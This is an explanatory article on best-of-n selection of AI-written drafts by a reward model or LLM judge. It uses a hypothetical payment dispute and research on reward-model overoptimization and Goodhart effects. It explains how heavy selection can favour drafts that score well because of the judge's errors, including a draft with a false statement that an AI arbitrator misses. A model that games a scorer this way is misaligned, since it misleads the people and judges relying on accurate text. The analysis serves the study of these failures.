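# Choosing the best of many AI drafts by a model's score, and when persuasive text becomes overoptimized

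## What does it mean to choose drafts by a model's score?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better text from a language model without changing the model. A person has the model write n versions of a text, a second program scores each one, and the person keeps the version with the highest score. Researchers use the method to steer chatbots toward answers that people like. Someone with a case to make, such as a party to a dispute or a grant applicant, can use it too. That person mostly wants to know whether the top-rated version will win, while everyone else has reason to ask whether it is more accurate or better argued than the first version would have been. Answering one of these questions may not answer the other.

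### How the drafts arise and what scores them

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. A program that always took the most likely token would produce much the same text on every run. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes the usual alternative, in which the program picks the next token at random from a shortlist of the more probable ones. A different token early on changes the probabilities of everything after it, so running one prompt sixteen times gives sixteen different drafts. Some will differ only in wording, while others will open with different facts, concede different points, or leave out an awkward document.

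The score can come from a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, where higher is supposed to mean better. According to *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024), developers usually train it on pairs of texts or adapt it from a language model. In the paired version, someone marks which of two responses to the same prompt is preferable, and the reward model learns to predict those marks. Its scores therefore estimate which text a reader would have picked. Unless the readers checked the facts, this training does little to make the scores reflect factual accuracy.

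A language-model judge does a similar job, but it is an ordinary language model with no special training, only instructions on what to look for. It returns a rating, a choice between two texts, or a verdict with reasons. Anyone who pastes two cover letters into a chatbot and asks which is stronger is using one. Either kind of model can be the *selector*, the model whose score the writer uses to choose among drafts.

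In best-of-n, a language model draws responses y₁ to yₙ independently for a prompt x, a reward model computes a score r(x, yᵢ) for each, and the procedure returns the response with the largest r (notation from *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$*, 2026). The drafts are not edited, so the winner is one the model might have produced on a single try, and selection only makes it more likely to be sent. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) points out that the method needs no access to the model's internals, so a customer of a commercial chatbot can use it as easily as the company that built it. Raising n moves the result further from what a single draft would have been. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) warns that if the score is imperfect, this can lead to texts that score well but are actually worse.

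### Sixteen statements in a payment dispute

Suppose a contractor claims $48,000 from a building owner for three pieces of extra work. The owner signed orders for two of them, but the claim for the third rests on a conversation at the site. Both sides have agreed to a decision on documents alone. The contractor gives an AI assistant the contract, invoices and emails and has it write 16 statements of claim. The contractor then has a model rate each statement from 0 to 10 and submits the one with the highest rating. The owner also files a statement, and another model, the *deciding judge*, reads both.

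Each of the 16 drafts has a selector's score, which the contractor can see. It also has a deciding judge's score, meaning how favourably the judge would rate the contractor's case after reading the draft. The contractor normally learns that score only after filing, if at all. Each draft also has some degree of *merit*, meaning whether its claims are accurate and how strong a case the documents support. The judge ought to be tracking merit. There is no official score for it, but parts of it are easy to check, such as whether the third order is signed.

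Some invented numbers show how these can come apart.

| | Selector's score | Deciding judge's score | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 drafts | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Draft 4 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Draft 9 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 |
| Draft 13 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 8.8 |

Draft 4 quotes contract clauses in confident legal prose but barely mentions the invoices. Draft 9 falsely states that the owner approved all three orders in writing. Draft 13 describes the two signed orders, acknowledges that the third was oral, and gives its date and the names of the people present.

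The contractor submits draft 4 because the selector rated it highest. The judge rates it below the average of the 16 drafts, so the contractor would have done better, on average, to send a single unscored draft. This selector–judge gap hurts the party who did the selecting.

If the contractor had a selector that agreed with the judge on every draft, it would submit draft 9, which has the best chance of winning because the judge did not catch a false sentence in it. That outcome suits the contractor, but not the owner or anyone who relies on the process to get payment disputes right. The problem here is the judge–merit gap. Closing the selector–judge gap doesn't close it and can make its effects worse, because a selector that reproduces the judge exactly also reproduces the judge's mistakes and picks the drafts that benefit from them. A contractor with a poor selector would pick those drafts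 mostly by luck.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for best-of-n, a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal, meaning no other reward model gets a better expected result from the same number of drafts. (This isn't true when developers use the reward model to train the language model, where a less accurate one can do better.) So if selection does harm, the reward model must have ranked some drafts incorrectly. But whether a ranking is correct depends on the standard used. A selector that ranks perfectly by the judge's standard submits draft 9, while one that ranks perfectly by merit submits draft 13. The judge would give draft 13 a 7.4, which is well above average but 1.2 points below what the false statement would get, and that difference gives the contractor an incentive to prefer the selector that follows the judge's standard.

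Research papers on this topic use terms that can obscure the distinction. The score being optimized is the *proxy score*, and the measure it stands in for is the *gold score*. The gold score is sometimes close to a measure of truth. In mathematics or programming, for example, it may be correctness, which a researcher can check. In other experiments it is a rating by human readers or by another model. When that kind of gold score falls, the selector is choosing drafts that the other rater scores lower. This is a selector–judge gap, and it may involve no loss of accuracy. So a finding that the gold score drops after some number of drafts could mean that the contractor begins to lose or that the contractor's statement becomes less true, depending on what the researchers used as the gold score.

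Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Best-of-n is an unusually clear case because all it does is pick the draft with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that drawing more samples makes it easier to find an output that scores high because of the reward model's errors.

### Models that already read the parties' papers

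The contractor's situation is only slightly ahead of current practice. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties let a neutral person decide their dispute, and the decision is called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a leading provider, launched an "AI Arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AAA trained the system on its past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The system uses OpenAI's models, as reported in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*.

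The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes how the system handles a case. Both parties submit position statements, evidence and legal authority. The system summarizes them, and the parties correct the summaries. It then analyses the key issues and drafts a proposed award, neither of which the parties see. A human arbitrator reviews and edits the analysis and draft, then decides the case. A statement that sways the model therefore shapes the draft award before the arbitrator reviews it, and its effect on the final decision depends on how closely the arbitrator reads the original documents.

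The system had issued no awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides must consent to its use, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). *The AI Arbitrator* also mentions plans to extend the system to other types of cases later in the year. California's legislature passed SB 574 without a vote against, and the bill went to the governor for signature at the end of August 2026, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026). The bill would forbid arbitrators to delegate their decisions to generative AI, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574*, an entry in a bill tracker. It would also make arbitrators responsible for their awards regardless of any AI assistance, which suggests that such assistance would remain lawful. An analysis for the California Assembly listed the AAA as an opponent of the bill.

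In March the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, a companion to its AI Arbitrator that one party can use alone. It applies the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator to that party's submissions and returns a simulated decision. The AAA offers it as an aid to strategy and settlement. The law firm Dechert advises parties to write with "AI readability" in mind, using clear headings and concise position statements, and notes that they can test their dispute packages on the simulator. A contractor who tests two versions of a statement and files the one that does better is doing best-of-n with n = 2, using a selector that the AAA built to resemble the judge. The selector–judge gap could then be quite small, and the human arbitrator's review would account for much of what remained.

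Other parties may not know whether a model is reading their papers, so they have to guess which model they are writing for, if any. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the plaintiff accused a human AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide the dispute. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), a federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, so it never ruled on the accusation. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

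The guess matters because models given the same file reach different verdicts. In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean of the crowdsourced dispute platform Kleros describe giving two models 99 real customer complaints against a cryptocurrency exchange, with the same instructions that human jurors had received. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' result. A newer version of Claude, Opus 4.8, reached the same verdict as Opus 4.7 in 88 cases. In 10 of the other 11, it ruled for the company where Opus 4.7 had ruled for the consumer.

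These figures do not measure the selector–judge gap directly. A judge that is harsher on every claimant could still rank 16 drafts of one claim in the same order, and then a more lenient selector would do no harm. But one of the changed cases suggests that the two versions can differ in more than harshness. A customer disputed a card charge of about $60 and pointed out that the exchange had produced no evidence of who authorized it. The older Claude found that persuasive. The newer one agreed that the exchange's defence was weak but still ruled against the customer, who had not proved the claim. A contractor who used the older version as selector might well end up with a draft that attacks the gaps in the owner's paperwork, when a draft built on the contractor's own paperwork would have done better with the newer version.

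### A mediator that selects for everyone

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, also selects drafts by a model's score, in this case to help a small group of people who disagree on a political question find a statement they can share. Each member writes an opinion. A language model then generates a set of candidate group statements, 32 for example, and a reward model predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, and the winning statement goes to the group. The members write criticisms, and the system generates and selects again. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests with 5,734 participants, who preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as more informative, clear and unbiased. When the researchers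 removed parts of the system, they found that the simulated election had the largest effect on how strongly people endorsed the result, so much of the benefit came from choosing among drafts.

The selector–judge gap is easy to observe in this design because the people whose approval the reward model predicts read the statement a moment later and can object if the prediction is wrong. The judge–merit gap is harder to see, since a group can endorse a sentence that is vague or mistaken, and a rating of "unbiased" is also an opinion. Tessler and colleagues did go beyond approval in one respect, with a computer analysis showing that successful statements incorporated dissenting voices while respecting the majority position. That is evidence of fairness to the group's members, but not of whether what they agreed on was accurate. The larger difference from the payment dispute is whose approval counts.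 The mediator needs a statement that people on both sides will accept, so a draft that misstates one side's position should lose votes. In the payment dispute, the owner has no vote on the contractor's drafts and first sees draft 9 once it is in the file.

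## How strong is the selection when a writer keeps the best of n drafts?

The strength of best-of-n selection can be calculated from the number of drafts alone, whatever the selector prefers. Suppose the contractor has 16 drafts of a statement of claim, keeps the one the selector scores highest, and asks the assistant for a seventeenth from the same prompt. Before scoring, each of the 17 drafts is equally likely to be the top-rated one, so the new draft has a 1/17 chance of beating the kept one. The kept draft therefore scores higher than the new one with probability 16/17, or about 94%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) use the same argument in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* to get n/(n+1) for any number of drafts n.

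This win rate is a poor measure of selection strength for large n because it gets close to 100%. The best of 100 drafts wins 99.0% of the time and the best of 1,000 wins 99.9%, even though selection is much stronger in the second case.

### From percentiles to KL divergence

Researchers usually measure selection pressure with KL divergence, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes as the amount of optimization done. It is based on the ratio of a text's probability under best-of-n to its probability on a single try. The divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio over the texts that best-of-n submits, measured in nats. If every submitted text were 2.72 times as likely under best-of-n as on a single try, the divergence would be about one nat.

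Converting each score to a percentile makes the calculation short. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) also uses this conversion. A draft's percentile, u, is the share of all the drafts the model might write that score no higher than that draft.

1. A single draft is equally likely to land at any percentile, so its probability density is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.
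2. The best of n drafts lands below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ.
3. Differentiating gives the density of the best draft, n·uⁿ⁻¹. Since the single draft's density is 1, this is also the ratio of the two probabilities.
4. The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. For the best of n drafts, log u averages −1/n.
5. So KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

For 16 drafts this comes to 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Best-of-n roughly takes the top 1/n of the distribution, so log n is a natural first guess, as OpenAI points out. The true figure is smaller because the best of 16 drafts lands in the top sixteenth only about 64% of the time, and somewhat lower otherwise.

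The ratio in step 3 can never exceed n, so picking from 16 independent drafts can make any kind of text at most 16 times as likely to be filed as it was on a single try. If one draft in a thousand contains the false statement that the owner approved all three orders, the contractor will file that statement at most 1.6% of the time, however highly the selector scores it. If one draft in twenty contains it, the cap is 80%, which offers little protection.

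### Why each doubling buys less

How much higher the winning score will be depends on how the scores are spread, so the contractor can't work it out from the win rate or the KL divergence. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the average score of the best draft is a standard quantity in statistics. A University of Washington table lists it for up to 39 draws, and Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the integral for larger numbers.

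| Drafts (n) | Chance of beating a fresh draft | KL divergence (nats) | Expected score of the best draft, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 32 | 97.0% | 2.50 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 3.24 |

If scores follow a bell curve, going from one draft to two raises the expected score of the best draft by 0.56 standard deviations, while going from 16 to 32 raises it by only 0.30. When a writer doubles the number of drafts, the new half contains the best draft only half the time, and the improvement is then usually small because higher scores quickly become rarer. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026), a paper about researchers who try many analyses and report the most striking one, gives an upper bound of √(2 log n) for the expected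 maximum. Doubling that bound requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 16 drafts to 65,536.

Each doubling of the number of drafts adds log 2 − 1/(2n) to the KL divergence, where n is the number of drafts before the doubling, and this soon settles near 0.69 nats. Later doublings therefore keep moving the text away from what a single draft would have been, by about the same amount each time, while the score rises less and less. The two columns fit a general result cited in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), that the gain in score can grow at most with the square root of the KL divergence. Reaching 10 nats this way takes about 60,000 drafts. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) drew that many in one experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but few litigants will.

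Only the last column assumes a bell curve. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compare the bell curve with the worst case, the distribution with the largest expected maximum for a given spread. The worst case is 2% higher for two independent draws, 15% higher for five and 63% higher for 20, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters for a handful of drafts but can matter a lot for many. If a selector usually gives middling scores and very occasionally an enormous one, keeping the best of many drafts would therefore raise the score much more than the table suggests. If scores are spread evenly between two limits, it would raise the score less, since even the highest possible score is then only 1.73 standard deviations above average.

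In the payment dispute, the 16 statements averaged 7.0 on the selector's scale, and draft 4 scored highest at 9.1. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, the table gives an expected best score of about 9.1 for 16 drafts, so draft 4's score is unremarkable. The runners-up also fit: the expected second and third scores are about 8.5 and 8.2, and drafts 9 and 13 scored 8.4 and 8.0. The best score would have averaged about 8.2 if the contractor had stopped at four drafts, and about 9.5 with 32. For 1,000 drafts the table gives 10.9, but the scale ends at 10, so the scores must stop following a bell curve before that point, and many drafts will share the top scores.

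### Ties and near-duplicates

Papers used to treat the KL formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, and that n/(n+1) is an upper bound on the win rate if a tie counts as half a win. In their simplest example, a model can write just two texts, equally likely, and one scores higher. As n grows, the writer almost always gets the better text, so the KL divergence levels off at log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the win rate at 75%, while the KL formula keeps rising.

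The formula is accurate when even the most likely text is so improbable that n drafts will almost certainly contain no repeats. Drafts of a statement of claim several pages long easily meet that condition, but answers to a question like "What is the capital of France?" do not. When Beirami and colleagues tried that question on a small Google model, the formula was already quite inaccurate at around 20 drafts.

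Tied scores are the more likely problem for the contractor, because a language-model judge asked for a rating tends to reuse a few numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined 5,000 prompts with four responses each and found that coarse ratings tied in 67% of the pairwise comparisons. Suppose a quarter of the contractor's possible drafts would score 9 and none would score higher. Sixteen drafts would then include at least one 9 about 99% of the time, and the contractor would have to pick among the 9s at random. More drafts can't raise the KL divergence above log 4, or 1.39 nats, which is about what ten drafts would give without ties. In Landesberg's test on pairs of responses, having the judge compare the two recovered much of the lost information.

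Near-duplicates cause a subtler loss. Sixteen drafts that differ only in phrasing can still get sixteen different scores, and the win rate and KL divergence are then exactly those in the table. But the scores will be close together, so the best draft will score only slightly higher than the others. Biau's model treats each score as the sum of a part that all the drafts share, such as the line of argument, and a part specific to each draft. Choosing among the drafts can't improve the shared part. If the scores of any two drafts have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1−ρ), a relationship that goes back at least to Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*. At a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain from sixteen drafts is 0.56 standard deviations, the same as from two independent ones. *UpSkill* (2026),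 a paper on training models to give more varied answers, uses the term "effective number of attempts" for this kind of reduction.

A model's drafts can be very similar. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) drew ten independent answers to each of 1,000 short open-ended questions from six models. They counted two answers as the same if a user who had read one would gain little from the other. By that standard, the ten answers included only 2.3 to 3.7 different ones on average, depending on the model. When the assistant used stored memories of earlier conversations, the range fell to between 1.7 and 3.0. A contractor whose assistant remembers months of discussion about the dispute may well get sixteen drafts that say much the same thing.

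Larger samples do not look much more varied. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two models each proposed 300 research directions, each combining three concepts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77% of the combinations shared at least two concepts with another combination in the set, and for Claude Opus 4.7, 96% did. Some of this overlap comes from the size of the set, since each proposal could match any of 299 others. Still, Claude used the same concept in 43% of its proposals. Neither experiment involved long persuasive documents, which can differ more in their details but probably not much more in their main argument.

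A writer can raise the effective number by changing the instructions between drafts. The contractor might ask for four statements built on the contract's wording, four on the invoices, four on the site conversation and four on the owner's conduct. *ESPO* (2026) describes a method for improving the prompts given to a model. Its candidate prompts came from four strategies run on the same model, and their results on 500 test questions had an average correlation of 0.48. At that correlation, sixteen drafts are worth about six independent ones. The figure may not carry over to statements of claim, because the candidates were prompts and the results were right or wrong answers. But it suggests that varied instructions help without making one model's drafts fully independent.

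In the contractor's example, suppose the choice of argument accounted for three quarters of the variance in the selector's scores. The scores of sixteen drafts of a single middling argument would then have half the standard deviation, and the best would score about 8.1 instead of 9.1.

Asking for all the drafts in one conversation is another way to get variety. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Niculae, 2025) found that candidates were more varied when the model wrote them as a list, or one after another with the earlier ones in view, than when it wrote each separately. The table is only a rough guide for such drafts, because they are not independent: the model writes each new one with the earlier ones in its context.

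### Revisions and redrafting until the score is high enough

The table applies to drafts drawn independently from the same source, not to successive revisions. Suppose a contractor gets a score, has the assistant improve the statement, and repeats this sixteen times. The last version builds on the fifteen before it, so it doesn't have the same chance as the others of being the best, and the n/(n+1) argument depends on equal chances. The cap on unlikely texts no longer holds either, because sixteen rounds of small changes can produce a statement that the assistant would almost never write in a single try. Gao and colleagues found a similar contrast in model training. With reinforcement learning, where every step starts from the result of the previous one, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, compared with the logarithm of n for best-of-n.

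Other writers keep asking for fresh drafts until one scores above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues derive a formula for this case. If a share w of drafts would pass the threshold, the writer needs 1/w drafts on average, the KL divergence is log(1/w), and the accepted draft beats a fresh one with probability 1 − w/2. A writer who accepts only a draft in the top sixteenth therefore needs 16 drafts on average, with a KL divergence of 2.77 nats and a 97% win rate. This is noticeably stronger selection than keeping the best of a fixed 16, for the same average number of drafts. A fixed batch may contain no draft that passes the threshold, and the writer would still keep the best one.

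### Toward the selector's taste

All of these figures would be the same whatever the score measured. Suppose the contractor ranked the 16 statements by how short they were. The shortest would still beat a fresh draft on brevity 94% of the time (ignoring ties), and its KL divergence from a single draft would still be 1.84 nats. Beirami and colleagues ran one of their tests with brevity as the score and got much the same KL curves as with a different score. Gao and colleagues note that a change in the text unrelated to quality can add to the KL divergence without moving either the proxy or the gold score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can have a large effect and add almost no KL divergence.

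The contractor's gain with the deciding judge depends on how closely the selector and the judge agree about these drafts. In the simplest case, both sets of scores follow bell curves and have a steady linear relationship. Biau's analysis of selection on a proxy shows that the average gain is then the value in the last column of the table multiplied by the correlation between the selector's scores and the judge's. With 16 drafts and a correlation of 0.5, the judge's score rises by 0.88 standard deviations on average. With no correlation it doesn't rise, and with a negative correlation it falls below the average for a single draft. The gain in merit can be calculated the same way, using the correlation between the selector's scores and merit.

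## When does a higher score stop meaning a better text?

If the selector's and the judge's scores follow bell curves and have a positive linear relationship, generating more drafts keeps improving the contractor's expected result, but by less and less. In experiments with reward models, however, the judge's score (the gold score) often rises, peaks, and then falls while the selector's score (the proxy score) is still climbing. Researchers call the decline overoptimization. It begins at the peak, or turning point, which is where a contractor would ideally stop generating drafts.

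### The experiment that measured the turning point

Finding a turning point takes a very large number of quality ratings, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model in place of human readers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and used them to produce the proxy scores. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers to a broad range of everyday instructions.

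Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell smoothly as n grew, but on single prompts it changed much less regularly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a single draft gave confused text about mussels. With 10 drafts, the selector chose "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it chose a description of a pothole, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

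The gold model rated "pothole" above "sponge", the usual answer to the riddle. The falling gold score in this experiment therefore reflects a gap between the selector and the judge, and the researchers did not measure whether the answers also became less accurate.

### Calculating the peak

The averaged results fit a short formula. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and a single draft, and let R be the gain in the gold score over a single draft, in standard deviations. Then

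R = d(α − βd)

where α is how fast the gold score rises at first and β is how strongly further selection drags it down. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula with data for up to 1,000 drafts, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 to see whether it still held, and it predicted the new results well.

The turning point follows in three steps.

1. Multiplied out, the formula is R = αd − βd², so its slope is α − 2βd.
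2. The slope is zero at d = α/2β. This is the peak, where the gain is α²/4β.
3. The gain itself returns to zero at d = α/β, twice as far out. Beyond that, the selected draft is on average worse than a single unselected one.

A given d corresponds to the number of drafts n for which KL = log n − (n−1)/n equals d². If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 drafts. If β is 0.5 instead, the peak is at d = 1, which is 1 nat or about 6 drafts. These values of α and β are invented, but for any fixed α, a larger β means the peak comes at fewer drafts.

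| Drafts | Gain in gold score, β = 0.25 | Gain in gold score, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 150 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | −0.52 |

Doubling β cuts the best number of drafts by a factor of more than 20, because n grows exponentially with the KL divergence. A contractor is therefore unlikely to guess the turning point from a general impression of how good the selector is. But the curve is quite flat around its peak. Sixteen drafts get 90% of the available gain in the first column and 87% in the second, even though 16 is far below the best number in one case and nearly three times the best number in the other. The difference between the two selectors becomes serious only at 100 drafts or more.

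### What moves the peak

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, β fell steadily as the proxy got larger, so the peak was higher and came after more selection. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons made a substantial difference, but repeating the same comparisons four times didn't help.

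The size of the model that wrote the drafts mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its drafts were better to begin with, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. By analogy, a contractor who pays for a better writing assistant gets better drafts but needs a better selector to choose safely among more of them.

These KL figures don't carry over to reinforcement learning, in which developers use the reward model to retrain the model that writes the drafts. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence for the same gain, and its results fit a different formula, R = d(α − β log d). A KL divergence of 4 nats may therefore be well past the turning point when choosing among drafts but far short of it in reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when compared by how far the proxy score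 had risen, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a clean rule for the effect of training data, which Gao and colleagues did not find. If developers trained the selector on M comparisons, and the writer allows a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), so the smaller of log M and K limits the gain.

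The limit from K holds even for a perfect selector. If gold scores follow a bell curve, a shift of K nats can raise the average by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For 16 drafts that is 1.92, slightly above the 1.77 that a perfect selector gets. The limit from M exists because the selector learns about at most 2M texts from M comparisons. In Aouad and colleagues' model, knowing the quality of one text doesn't help predict the quality of another, so a selector can do no better than find the best text in its training data. The expected best of 2M draws from a bell curve is at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. If only a fraction p of the texts suit the prompt, 2pM replaces 2M in this bound.

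Their experiment was a larger version of Gao and colleagues', with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 drafts per prompt. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, each proxy's best gold score closely followed √log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99. R² was still about 0.95 when random noise had changed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fit about as well, so the exact shape is less certain there. Growth at this rate is very slow, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √log M by only 40%.

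The rule gives a ceiling on the gain, which flattens out once K passes log M, and nothing in the rule makes the gold score fall. Real selectors can do worse than the ceiling because they judge unfamiliar texts by their resemblance to familiar ones, which can be misleading. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), so the number of drafts worth choosing from is roughly proportional to the number of relevant comparisons. At 16 drafts, or 1.84 nats, the data would limit the gain more than the number of drafts does only if the selector had seen fewer than three relevant comparisons. Three is very few, but a reward model trained on ordinary chatbot conversations may not have seen any construction claims at all.

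### Why noise alone does not cause a fall

Gao and colleagues discuss the possible causes using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification of Goodhart effects. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, where the proxy score equals the gold score plus random noise. The top-rated draft then scores highest partly because it is good and partly by luck. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

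If the gold score and the noise are independent and both follow bell curves, the share of any proxy gain that is real equals the variance of the gold score divided by the variance of the proxy score. This share is also ρ², the square of the correlation between the two scores. The best of n drafts beats the average by m standard deviations of the proxy score, where m is the expected maximum for n draws (1.77 for 16). Because noise widens the spread of the proxy score, one of its standard deviations equals 1/ρ standard deviations of the gold score. The gold score therefore rises by ρ² × m/ρ, or ρ × m, of its own standard deviations, which matches Biau's analysis.

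Even with a correlation of only 0.3, picking the top-scoring of 1,000 drafts raises the gold score by 0.97 standard deviations. But the contractor would badly overestimate the gain. Draft 4 scored 2.1 points above the average of the 16 drafts, and if ρ is 0.3, we should expect only 9% of that, or about 0.2 points, to be real. The next section discusses how large ρ is for actual language-model judges.

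Causal Goodhart looks much the same in the data, but here the selector rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, and selection then yields long answers that are no more informative. Similarly, a construction claim that refers to many exhibits is probably stronger than average because there are many exhibits to refer to, but choosing the draft that mentions them most often doesn't add exhibits to the claim.

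A fall in the gold score needs another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, where the relationship between proxy and gold scores holds for ordinary texts but breaks down for extreme ones. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths the reward model saw in training, but worse well beyond it. They interpret α as reflecting the regressional loss and β as reflecting the extremal loss. The fourth type, adversarial Goodhart, requires a writer that deliberately exploits the selector, and they did not expect to see it in models as weak as theirs.

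### The top of the ranking decides

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for when adding drafts lowers the expected gold score. It uses a curve that shows the average gold score at each percentile when all the drafts the assistant might write are ranked by the selector's score. The expected gold score under best-of-n is a weighted average of this curve, and the weight at percentile u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, the probability density of the best draft's percentile. Half of the winners come from the top 4% of the ranking with 16 drafts, and from the top 1% with 64. So adding drafts can lower the expected gold score only if the curve turns downward somewhere, and a downturn confined to the top 1% has little effect until the number of drafts approaches 100.

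This is why ordinary measures of a selector's accuracy can miss the problem. They average over the whole ranking, most of which best-of-n never uses. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulations, a selector with 83% rank accuracy still led to a falling gold score.

Whether the curve bends depends on the kind of errors the selector makes. Gui and colleagues prove the following for gold scores with an upper and lower limit.

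| Errors in the selector's score | What happens to the gold score as n grows |
|---|---|
| Bell curve | Keeps rising toward the best possible |
| Laplace distribution, whose extremes are more common | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy tails, with occasional enormous errors | Rises at first, then returns to the average of a single draft |
| Bell curve, but wider for worse drafts | Can end up below a single draft |

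The first three rows assume that the errors are independent of the draft's quality. If the errors follow a bell curve, each additional point of error is much less likely than the one before, so an extreme score most likely comes partly from real quality. If the errors have heavy tails, an error of 12 points is not much rarer than an error of 10. An extreme score then reflects only a huge scoring error, and the draft is no better than average. In the simulations, a higher correlation between the scores made the fall in quality later and smaller but did not prevent it.

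The last row is probably the most relevant to a dispute. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Even if correct answers score higher on average, wrong ones get the top score when n is large enough if their scores are more spread out.

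Suppose half of the contractor's possible drafts are accurate, and the selector's scores for them average 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.8. The other half contain a false statement. Their scores average only 6.5, because many of them contradict the invoices in a way the selector detects. But their standard deviation is 1.2, because an undetected false statement makes the claim look excellent. About 73% of drafts that score 8 are accurate, compared with 69% at 9 and 44% at 10. Moderate selection would therefore make the filed statement more likely to be accurate than a random draft, but heavy selection would make it less likely.

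Yano and colleagues estimate the number of drafts at which the best wrong answer is expected to score as high as the best right one as exp[(difference in means)² / 2(difference in standard deviations)²]. For the contractor this is exp(1/0.32), or about 23. The estimate uses an approximation of the expected maximum that is too high for small samples. Using exact values, the best accurate and best inaccurate drafts have the same expected score, 9.5, when there are about 100 of each. The share of accurate winners starts to decline well before that, because it depends on how the two kinds of draft compare at every high score.

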